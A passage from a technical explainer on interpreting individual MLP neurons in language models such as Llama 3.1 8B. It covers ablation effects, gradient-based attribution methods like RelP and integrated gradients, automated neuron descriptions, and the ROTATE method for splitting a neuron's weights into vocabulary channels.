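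The evidence shows that a neuron can look like a backup when it was already opposing the ablated neuron before the ablation. It doesn't rule out components that switch on only after an ablation. It covers one task, read at one position, and the ratio of 52 to 16 is specific to this sample because of the selection by vocabulary.

### Comparing direct and total effects

Most single-neuron ablations have little measurable effect, whatever the neuron does, because models tolerate a good deal of damage. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports only moderate changes in prediction error after masking 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in the input projection of the MLP layers. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four benchmarks fell to zero only after the model had lost almost 10% of all its neurons at random. If either of two neurons can do the same job,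 ablating one alone has almost no effect, so both must be ablated together to show that the job matters.

The table assumes that both measurements use the same replacement value and the same target. "Large" has no agreed threshold, but a neuron can be compared with randomly chosen neurons from the same layer.

| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Later components erase the output or make up for its loss, or a smaller normalisation scale boosts what remains | Repeat with the final scale frozen, then compare each later component's contribution before and after the ablation. A component that opposed the neuron in the unmodified run points to erasure |
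| Small | Large | Later components use the output, or the neuron works through the final scale, as entropy neurons do | Freeze the final scale. If the effect remains, hold later layers at their original outputs one at a time to find the route |
| Large | Large, same sign | The neuron acts mainly on the logits directly, or later gains and losses happen to cancel | Hold all later layers at their original outputs and see whether the effect changes, then try other texts |
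| Large | Large, opposite sign | Later components overcompensate, the neuron also feeds a competing answer, or the replacement value is spoofing the model | Try a matched text or the optimal constant. If the sign stays reversed, find the later component whose contribution changed most |

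## Estimating a neuron's total effect with gradients

Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every neuron, and Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token position. Gradients estimate the total effect of every neuron at every position at once. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, starts from one output number and works backwards through the model. It finds how fast that number would change if any one activation changed slightly.

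### Activation times gradient

Let $m$ be the target, such as a logit or a difference between two logits. If the gradient stayed the same all the way from a reference value $a_{\text{ref}}$ to the neuron's actual activation $a_i$, the neuron's total effect would be

$$(a_i - a_{\text{ref}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

With a reference of zero, the estimate is the neuron's activation times the gradient. When the reference comes from a matched text, researchers call the method attribution patching. It takes one forward pass on each text and one backward pass.

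A neuron needs both factors to get a high score. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses attribution patching on single neurons, gives the example of choosing a verb form. Many neurons may respond differently to two nouns without affecting the choice of verb form, and the gradient is meant to filter them out.

For a neuron in the last MLP layer, the estimate has a familiar value. The logit of token $t$ is $(\gamma \odot u_t)\cdot x_{\text{final}}/s$, and the final stream contains the term $a_i w_i$. If one treats the normalisation scale $s$ as a constant,

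$$a_i\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial a_i} = \frac{a_i \times \big[(\gamma\odot u_t)\cdot w_i\big]}{s}$$

which is exactly the neuron's measured direct contribution. For neuron A of the toy model it gives 2 × 2 / 7.5 = 0.533 for "Paris", as before.

Ordinary backpropagation also includes the neuron's effect on the scale $s$, rather than freezing it. In a model with RMSNorm, this subtracts $z_t\,(x \cdot w_i)/(x\cdot x)$ from the gradient. The table compares both versions with the effect of removing each piece of the toy stream.

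| Piece | Activation × gradient, scale frozen | Activation × gradient, scale free | Actual removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.533 | 0.344 | 0.444 |
| Neuron B | 0 | −0.683 | −0.711 |
| Everything else | 0.533 | 0.339 | 0.442 |
| Sum | 1.067 | 0 | 0.175 |

For A, one gradient estimate is too high and the other is too low. For B, which affects the logit only through the scale, the ordinary gradient is nearly right and the frozen version gives zero. But the ordinary scores add up to zero, so we can't use them to divide the logit among its sources.

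### Indirect paths from earlier layers

A neuron in an earlier layer also affects the logit through the layers above it. Its gradient includes these effects because backpropagation multiplies the output weights by the derivatives of every later layer. With the scale frozen, and leaving out other positions for the moment, the estimate is

$$\frac{a_i \times \big[(\gamma\odot u_t)\cdot J w_i\big]}{s}$$

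where $J$ is the same product of later layers' derivatives that the weight projection replaces with the identity matrix. Here the derivatives come from the text in question and not from an average over many texts.

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) expands one block of this product. If $A$ and $M$ stand for the derivatives of the block's attention layer and MLP layer, a small vector $v$ that enters the block leaves it as

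$$(I+M)(I+A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv$$

The four terms are the paths that bypass both layers, pass through attention only, pass through the MLP only, and pass through both. A neuron with ten blocks above it has $4^{10}$ such paths, more than a million, and only the one that bypasses everything is the direct contribution. Backpropagation sums all the paths without listing them. It also includes paths that go through attention to later positions, so neurons at earlier tokens get scores too.

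Suppose again that neuron B is in an early layer and that a later layer adds half of coordinate 4 to coordinate 1. B's output weights then reach the end of the model as (2, 0, 0, 4). With the same final scale, B's score for "Paris" is 3 × 2 / 7.5 = 0.8, all of it indirect.

### Integrated gradients

Neuron A's effect on "Paris" is hard to estimate from one gradient because the gradient changes along the way. It is 0.274 when A's activation is 0 and 0.172 when the activation is 2. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, replaces the gradient at one point with its average along a straight line:

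$$(a_i - a_{\text{ref}})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{\,a_{\text{ref}}+\alpha(a_i-a_{\text{ref}})}\, d\alpha$$

For neuron A, the average gradient is 0.222, and multiplying it by 2 gives 0.444, the actual effect of removing the neuron. This always works for a single neuron because integrating a derivative over an interval gives the change across that interval. But it saves no computation, since each neuron needs several passes of its own and one ablation would give the same answer.

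The method takes little compute only when many activations change together. The scores then divide the joint change among the neurons, so a neuron's share can differ from the effect of ablating it alone. In practice, a sum over a few steps, often ten, approximates the integral.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three versions for neurons inside a model. The first moves the activations from their reference values to their actual values. The other two move the input embeddings from the reference text to the actual text, which changes the activations in turn. The second version, conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, then adds up the products. The third averages the gradient over all the steps and multiplies it by the total change in the activation, which is accurate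 only if the activation changes at a steady pace. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 entirely in the last of ten steps, and the gradient is 2 in that step and 0 before it. Conductance then gives 2, while the third version gives 0.2.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many MLPs, and the router may select different experts at the intermediate points than on the real text. Researchers must therefore also decide whether to rerun the router at every step or keep the experts it selected on the real input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares the two options. A published score for such a model is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers used.

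### RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass but changes how that pass treats nonlinear steps. It leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the model makes its usual prediction. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules for the backward pass from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that traces an output back through a network while keeping the total credit constant. Arora and colleagues independently developed the same idea and applied it to single neurons.

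| Operation | What the backward pass holds constant |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | The normalisation scale |
| Attention | How much each position attends to each other position |
| GELU or Swish | The factor that multiplies the input, $\Phi(z)$ in GELU and $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in Swish |
| Product in a gated MLP | Half of the product, which halves the gradient |

The rule for the nonlinearity replaces the curve's slope with the ratio of output to input, which can be very different. For example, Swish reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at an input of about −1.28, where its slope is zero. An ordinary gradient passes no credit back through that point, although the output isn't zero. RelP instead uses the ratio, −0.28 / −1.28 = 0.22.

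The halving prevents double counting. The gated neuron from the beginning has a gate reading of 3, an input reading of −2 and an activation of about −5.7. With the Swish factor held constant, the activation is proportional to the product of the two readings. Multiplying each reading by its gradient therefore gives about −5.7 for the gate and −5.7 for the input, which add up to twice the activation. Halving the gradients corrects the total. Without the halving, credit would double at each gated layer, so a path through five of them would get 32 times too much.

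Arora and colleagues prove that the scores at any depth add up to the target under these rules, provided the reference is zero and there are no bias terms. Only the first rule affects the score of a neuron in the last MLP layer, so that neuron's RelP score for a logit is its direct contribution to the logit.

Freezing parts of the model also excludes some real effects. RelP scores for entropy neurons in the last layer are near zero, because these neurons work through the final scale. RelP also leaves out the effect that the GPT-2 medium neuron has by making a head in the next layer attend to the start of the text. An ordinary gradient includes both effects, though perhaps inaccurately. A RelP score therefore estimates a neuron's total effect, excluding what it does by changing the scale or where heads attend.

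Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with actual patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other something. The second prompt in each pair swaps the names. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, the correlation with actual patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP was also better on seven other models of up to 7 billion parameters, but its advantage was smaller for attention outputs. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 had not made attribution patching more accurate, so freezing the LayerNorm scale probably doesn't explain the gain on its own.

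These results are for the outputs of whole layers, and RelP's advantage varies. On a benchmark that scores connections between attention heads and MLP layers, Arora and colleagues report an average of 0.08 (lower is better) for both RelP and attribution patching on Llama 3.1, and 0.10 for the better version of integrated gradients.

### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues tested neuron scores on pairs such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are", and "The parent", which should be followed by "is". Three other sentence patterns add a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where "cars" stands between the subject and the verb. For each pattern, the researchers computed scores on 300 pairs, selected the highest-scoring neurons as a circuit, and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. They counted a neuron at two token positions as two items.

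To test a circuit $C$, they set everything of the same kind outside it to its average activation and measured $m$, the logit difference between the two verb forms. Faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all these components set to their averages. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full preference for the correct verb. For completeness they ablated the circuit instead and kept the rest, and here a score near 0 is best. All the final tests used ablation in the original model, so errors in the gradient scores could produce a poor circuit but not a falsely good result.

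With integrated gradients, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. Gemma-2 2B and 9B showed the same advantage. This fits the argument that the nonlinearity makes single neurons special, since nothing similar makes the output's coordinates special.

Some papers also call those output coordinates "neurons", which has made neurons look less useful than they are. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work compared sparse autoencoders (separately trained networks that re-express activations as a larger set of features) with a baseline of MLP outputs.

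Switching to RelP reduced the circuits further, to about 200 neurons with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoder features. RelP used one backward pass, while integrated gradients had used ten. The ranking also held when the scores used zero as the reference instead of a matched text.

Measuring only direct contributions would have missed much of this circuit. In the pattern with "near the cars", the important neurons at the subject and the preposition were mostly in middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, for instance, activates positively on plural nouns in several languages. At the position of "secretaries", it can't contribute directly to the prediction of the verb, because the model makes that prediction several tokens later. The important neurons at the last noun were mostly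 in very late layers and related to the form of the verb.

RelP can also score the connection between two neurons by using the later neuron's activation as the target. Blocking the gradient at the MLP layers in between excludes routes through other neurons and leaves only the more direct ones. Among the top 1,000 neurons, the blocked version reached over 80% faithfulness with about a tenth of the candidate connections, and did better than both the unblocked version and integrated gradients.

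### State capitals

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers used the sum of the five highest logits as the target and kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They also excluded 12 neurons that turned up at many positions in every dataset.

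For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer, and in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

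Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Its activation on these questions is negative, so it promotes the tokens at the bottom of its weight projection. Multiplying this one activation by factors from 0 to 2 was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that the neuron matters for the second step of the reasoning, and it doesn't depend on the gradient the researchers used to find the neuron.

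The choice of target is less convincing, because neurons that raise every logit equally also get credit when the target is a sum of logits. Using the difference between the logits of "Austin" and "Texas" would have avoided this, but requires naming the alternative in advance.

### Neuron communities

Both experiments started from a task the researchers had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched ten million texts for groups of neurons that work together. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on each text and, at the last position, computed the size of each neuron's activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top token with respect to that activation. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and split the resulting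 network into communities of at most 128 neurons.

One check on the scores compared the 40 top-scoring neurons in layer 18 with those that earlier work had linked to addition. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 known neurons on plain sums and 14 of 15 on questions about weekdays.

They then tested the communities on new texts by setting activations to zero. They measured the change in the whole prediction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

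$$D = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p$ is the original prediction and $q$ the prediction after the ablation. A community explains a text if it passes three tests within the same set of layers:

1. Removing the community's neurons changes the prediction substantially ($D \ge 0.7$).
2. Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers also changes it substantially ($D \ge 0.7$).
3. Removing all of them except the community changes it little ($D \le 0.2$).

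The second and third tests always leave intact a few neurons that score high on more than a fifth of all texts. The set of layers can be a single layer, and the rest of the model runs normally. Explaining a text therefore means accounting for what those layers contribute to the prediction, which is often only a small part of the computation.

In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues built communities from one million texts using different neuron scores. The table gives the share of 852,263 test texts that at least one of the first 10,000 communities explained.

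| Score used to select neurons | Texts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, top token | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient, top token | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, margin between top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
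| Neurons shuffled between communities | 2.91% |

The last row is the chance level, measured on communities with the same sizes and layers as those the standard score found, but with their neurons swapped at random within each layer. The scores based only on activation did no better than chance, even when weighted by the length of the output weights. This agrees with Yu and Ananiadou's finding that large activations are a poor guide to which neurons support an answer.

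The differences among the top four rows mean less. The tests measure changes in the model's own prediction, so they may favour a score that targets the model's top token. The percentages also depend on the grouping method and the thresholds, so they don't measure how closely a score matches the effect of ablating a single neuron.

With all ten million texts, coverage was 10.3%. It fell to 8.7% when one community had to explain at least four layers together, and to 3.3% when it had to explain at least twelve.

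Testing neurons one at a time can mislead, as one community of six neurons in layers 2 to 14 shows. These neurons promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On texts ending in "an", removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing everything in those layers except the six and four of the spared neurons gave only 0.053. Yet with the other MLP neurons in those layers already off, removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the remaining five could still promote those words, so an ablation study of single neurons might have rejected all six.

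### Learning the scores

A gradient describes the model as it is, with every component active. Matryoshka attribution instead learns a ranking by switching off many components at once. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every component $i$ a trainable score $S_i$, starting at zero, and repeat these steps on pairs of matched texts:

1. Choose a random number $k$ of components to keep.
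2. Compute a weight $\alpha_i = \sigma(S_i + c)$ for each component, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c$ is the constant that makes the weights add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component's output replaced by $\alpha_i$ times its own output plus $1-\alpha_i$ times its output on the other text.
4. Adjust the scores to improve the answer to the first text.

Because $k$ varies, the scores have to work for both small and large circuits. The method is closely related to the gradient estimates. The gradient for the first adjustment is the activation difference times the gradient, measured in the partly replaced model, with the average subtracted. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores match a form of integrated gradients. Further training can correct the errors of both estimates.

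Matryoshka attribution leads a public benchmark for finding circuits with a score of 5.6. The next entry, which ranked connections between attention heads and MLP layers, scored 1.95. The score averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and a perfect copy of the model would get about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that oppose it.

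The paper acknowledges this problem and adds a second measure, which counts how often a small circuit still favours the right answer. On that measure, Matryoshka attribution was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component. On the original measure, it was best for every kind, including single neurons. Its results differed from those of the weaker gradient methods mostly for MLP layers, which contain the neurons, and hardly at all for attention heads. This suggests that plain gradients are least reliable for MLP layers.

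The learned scores have no unit. They rank neurons by importance across a whole set of texts, but do not measure how much a neuron changes a logit on a single text.

### Tracing credit without gradients or interventions

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a method that traces the ordinary direct contributions in a single run of the model back to the input tokens. UNPACK divides an MLP layer's contribution among its neurons according to what each adds towards the target. It then divides each neuron's credit among earlier components in proportion to their share of the neuron's input before the nonlinearity. For an attention head, it divides the credit first among the positions the head attends to, then among the components that wrote to those positions.

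The simplest version of UNPACK holds an attention head's query (the vector it matches against other positions) fixed and traces credit only to the components at those positions that matched it. A fuller version also traces credit through the query and the information the head copies. On 100 prompts with two names in GPT-2 small, the fuller version gave the most credit to the correct name 97% of the time, while the comparable simple version did so 21% of the time.

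Dividing credit in proportion also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two components add 5 and −4 to a neuron's input, the total is 1, so their shares of one unit of credit are 5 and −4. UNPACK limits this by dividing each contribution by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, here 7.2, which gives shares of 0.69 and −0.56 that no longer add up to one.

Chen, van Stein and Plaat tested the full procedure on one type of task, and for tokens and attention heads rather than single neurons. They describe its result as what the model computed, not what it would compute after a change. A neuron can therefore receive a lot of credit even if another neuron would compensate for its ablation.

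### Where gradients fail

A gradient is reliable only for small changes, and ablation is often a large one. For example, suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions and scores the first 8 higher than the second. The first position then gets 99.97% of the attention, and a small change in either score has almost no effect. If an ablation lowers the difference by 10, the gradient predicts that attention to the first position will fall by about 0.3 percentage points, but it actually falls to 12%.

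This is saturation, and it also happens in the other direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A neuron that causes such a change can have a gradient close to zero. *AtP* (2024) found that many of the components that attribution patching wrongly scored near zero were linked to saturated attention.

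Cancellation can also hide an important neuron. If a neuron adds 1 to a logit directly and its effect through later layers subtracts 0.8, its total effect is 0.2. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1 instead of −0.8, the estimated total is zero. *AtP* breaks up such cancellations by repeating the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one later layer at a time. This corrected the largest underestimates among neurons. Two of the neurons whose estimates it corrected had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects.

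In deep networks, the gradient can also differ a lot between nearby inputs, so its value at one point is partly noise. Averaging the gradient along a path reduces this noise, as do RelP's fixed slopes.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the combined error of attribution patching as the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on factual questions. In Gemma-2-9B, it was 61% on factual questions. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded, not from the nonlinearity at the component itself.

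They correct for this with the second derivative $H$. If the activation changes by $\delta$, the corrected estimate for a single neuron is

$$\delta\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,H\delta^2$$

For neuron A, with the scale free to change, adding the second term raises the estimate from 0.344 to 0.435, close to the true 0.444. A high ratio of the second term's size to the first's, 0.27 here, suggests that the estimate may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

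The correction reduced errors by 72% to 90% for attention heads, but only by 2% to 7% for neurons measured after the nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang attribute the small gain for neurons to the nearly linear response to these activations. On factual questions, most of the error remained after correction even for the other components. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 53% to 49% at best.

Ablating the top-scoring neurons afterwards takes only a few runs and shows which scores are too high. It can't find neurons whose scores were wrongly close to zero, because those neurons aren't ablated. Ablating a random sample of low-scoring neurons as well helps estimate how many the gradient missed.

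## Describing a neuron in words from weights or from activations

A model such as Llama 3.1 8B has too many neurons for people to study one by one. Researchers therefore have language models write a short description of each neuron, such as "terms related to reinforcement learning", which lets people search for neurons by topic. The language model can base its description on the texts that activate the neuron most, or on the tokens that score highest and lowest when the neuron's weights are projected onto the vocabulary.

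A description of a neuron may cover what activates it, what it promotes, or both. Activating texts are direct evidence about what activates the neuron, and projections of its input and gate weights are less direct evidence. The projection of its output weights is evidence about what it promotes. A description can be good for what activates the neuron and poor for what it promotes, or the reverse, so it matters which of the two a test measures.

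### Describing the texts that activate a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 excerpts on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and asked for a short explanation. To score the explanation, they gave it to GPT-4 with some text and had GPT-4 predict, or "simulate", the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the simulated and true activations. They did this for every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI, which published the work, called the explanations imperfect, and Choi, Huang and colleagues note in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024) that the average score was 0.151.

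Choi and colleagues improved the procedure and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. From a large collection of chats and web pages, they took the excerpts with each neuron's most positive activations and, separately, those with its most negative ones.
2. They gave a describing model 10 to 20 of these excerpts with the most active tokens marked, and sampled 25 descriptions.
3. They scored each description by simulation on 25 new excerpts, of which 20 activated the neuron strongly and 5 were random.
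4. They kept the description with the highest score.

Sampling many descriptions of a neuron helps because most of them can be useless. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, one description listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" and scored 0.86. Four others, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored between 0.01 and 0.28.

The first step treats positive and negative activations separately because the neurons are gated. The two are sometimes related. For example, one neuron activates most negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest and most positively on mentions of the east.

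On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged a score of 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. The expert could see the simulator's scores and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the describing model had 25 attempts. Choi and colleagues had also trained the simulator on machine-written descriptions. When they used an ordinary prompted model instead, the averages were 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The machine seems to be at least about as good as the expert, for roughly $0.046 per neuron, but the absolute scores depend heavily on the simulator.

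### Weaknesses of the simulation score

A description can be too broad and still score well. EleutherAI, a research organisation, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the description mentions only the word "stop". If every "stop" in the scoring excerpts happens to follow "don't" or "won't", the description can get a perfect score. For a rare event that either happens or doesn't, the correlation is approximately

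$$\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

where precision is the share of predicted activations that are real and recall is the share of real activations that the description predicts. In ordinary text where only a tenth of the occurrences of "stop" follow "don't" or "won't", precision is 0.1, recall is 1 and the correlation is about 0.32. Choi and colleagues added random excerpts to penalise broad descriptions, but five short excerpts will seldom contain "stop" at all.

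Most of the scoring excerpts also come from the top of the neuron's activation range. Choi and colleagues found that the neurons with the most influence on a behaviour sometimes had activations below the top of their range, where the description may not apply. They also found neurons with descriptions about the Bible that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

Sampling texts from the whole range of activations reduces this problem. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) divide a feature's activations into 20 ranges and draw 100 texts, favouring the ranges with few examples so that the sample includes rare strong activations. They studied features that are active on few tokens. Ordinary neurons tend to have noisier activations, so their weaker examples may be harder to summarise.

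Simulation doesn't test whether the neuron affects anything. Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested Bills and colleagues' explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They checked whether each neuron activated on all texts about the concept in its explanation and on no others, and they intervened on the neuron to see whether the concept affected the model's output through it. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described showed little or no causal effect.

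### Testing what activates a neuron and what it promotes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that activates on phrases about bidding and business competition and promotes words about war. A description of only the inputs or only the outputs would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war".

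They test each half separately. In the input-side test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the neuron's average peak activation is higher on the first five. An unrelated description should pass about half the time. The test is lenient because even a small difference in the right direction counts.

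In the output-side test, the model under study continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the researchers hold the neuron at a high activation. Three prompts at four strengths give 12 texts, and the researchers repeat this with two randomly chosen neurons. A judge model then reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so chance accuracy is one in three. The researchers choose the strengths so that each neuron changes the next-token prediction by the same amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a gated neuron's usual activations are negative, holding it at a high positive value would produce the opposite of its usual effect.

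Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare three sources of evidence for the describing model:

- **Activating texts**, as in the procedure of Bills and colleagues.
- **Projected tokens**, the top and bottom 50 tokens in the projection of the output weights, which takes one matrix multiplication.
- **Logit changes**, the tokens whose logits change most on average over 32 random prompts when the researchers hold the neuron at a high activation. These changes include the effects of later layers.

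The table gives the share of descriptions that passed the input-side test for 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 95% margins of error are 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

| Evidence for the description | Passed the input-side test |
|---|---|
| Activating texts, best of several descriptions (Choi and colleagues) | 89.8% |
| Activating texts | 85.6% |
| Projected tokens | 71.2% |
| Logit changes | 74.0% |
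| Activating texts and projected tokens | 86.7% |
| Activating texts and logit changes | 87.2% |
| Projected tokens and logit changes | 72.4% |
| All three | 86.2% |

The projection of a neuron's output weights is therefore fairly informative about what activates the neuron, even though those weights play no part in computing the activation. Adding tokens from this projection to the activating texts hardly changed the result for neurons. For sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2, combinations of sources beat the best single source by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

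On the output side, the ranking reverses, and descriptions from projected tokens or logit changes beat those from activating texts across all the models and kinds of feature. But for components of MLP layers, even the best methods identified the right texts only 45% to 50% of the time, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the stream gradually, which makes single components harder to steer. Projected tokens did worst in early layers, as one would expect from a method that leaves out all later layers.

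A high input-side score doesn't guarantee a high output-side score, or vice versa. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found a negative correlation between several input-side scores and a score based on interventions.

To see how the two kinds of description relate, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the descriptions of 100 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B. They considered only descriptions that passed both tests:

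| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| They describe much the same thing | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that combine into a fuller account | 23% |
| The projected tokens give a broader concept than the texts | 23% |
| They have no clear connection | 13% |

For one feature of the second kind, the texts are about political events and the tokens are about days, weeks and months. Agreement may be lower across all features, because this sample excludes every description that failed a test.

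Weights can also help find activating texts that a dataset lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that a public database listed as "dead" because no text in its collection activated them. They built new prompts from the projected tokens and the logit changes, and these prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP layers. For nearly three quarters of the features that activated, one such token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Some features therefore appear dead only because the dataset lacks text that activates them. Most of the dead features in MLP layers remained inactive, and it is still unclear whether they do anything.

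### ROTATE: splitting a neuron into channels

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and their projections mix these concepts into one ranking. ROTATE, which Avrahamy and colleagues used to find the vocabulary channels of neuron 9005, is meant to give each concept its own direction. It uses high kurtosis as the sign that a direction has a clear theme.

Let $w$ be one of the neuron's weight vectors and $U$ the unembedding. ROTATE looks for a vector $v$ that minimises

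$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(Uv)\big) \;+\; 1 - \frac{w\cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises a low cosine similarity between $v$ and the original weights. Without the penalty, the search could settle on a high-kurtosis direction that has nothing to do with the neuron. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. With $\lambda = 0.3$, one of the values that Avrahamy and colleagues tried, raising the kurtosis from 10 to 100 lowers the loss by about 0.67. That is enough to offset a fall in cosine similarity from 1 to 0.4, so a channel can point quite far from the neuron's own direction.

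ROTATE doesn't adjust $v$ directly. It reflects $w$ in a plane through the origin and adjusts the vector $h$ perpendicular to that plane:

$$v = w - 2\,\frac{h\cdot w}{h\cdot h}\,h$$

For example, if $w$ is (3, 4) and $h$ is (−2, 4), then $h \cdot w$ is 10 and $h \cdot h$ is 20, so $v$ is (3, 4) − (−2, 4) = (5, 0). A reflection keeps the vector's length, and one reflection can turn $w$ into any other vector of that length by setting $h = w - v$, so the search can reach every direction. This explains why using two reflections, which together make a true rotation, gave practically the same results.

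The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Hide known glitch tokens.
2. Start from a random $h$ and adjust it by gradient descent, for up to 3,000 steps. The resulting $v$ is a channel.
3. Find the tokens whose scores in this channel are more than a set number of standard deviations from the average, and hide them from later kurtosis calculations.
4. Return to the original weights, choose a new random $h$, and repeat until there are 50 channels.

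Hiding the tokens is essential. When Avrahamy and colleagues ran 20 rounds on gate weights with the tokens hidden, the channels together accounted for 78% of the original vector's length. Without hiding, they accounted for only 19%, because nearly every round found the same direction again. Subtracting each channel from the weights before the next round, a more common approach, also worked less well than hiding the tokens.

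The channels don't depend much on the random starting points. In four runs on 50 neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues paired each channel with its closest match in another run, and the pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. This makes it unlikely that the channels are accidents of the search, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

ROTATE can split each of a gated neuron's three weight vectors into channels. For neuron 496 in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, selected channels concern instructions, acceptance and fees in the gate weights; instructions, loyalty and control in the input weights; and following, orders and submission in the output weights. If these channels reflect how the model uses the neuron, the neuron responds to instructions and promotes words about obeying them.

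### Do the channels match the neuron's behaviour?

Avrahamy and colleagues tested channels of the gate weights for 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model wrote a description of each channel. As in the input-side test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, another model then wrote sentences that should or shouldn't activate the neuron, this time 40 of each. A channel passed if the difference in peak activation between the two sets was statistically significant.

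For comparison, they took the 15 sparse autoencoder features that best matched each neuron's gate weights and described them the same way. They also used existing descriptions of these features from a public database. The table shows the share that passed.

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Autoencoder features, same description method | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
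| Autoencoder features, existing descriptions | 45% | 41% | 33% | 35% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

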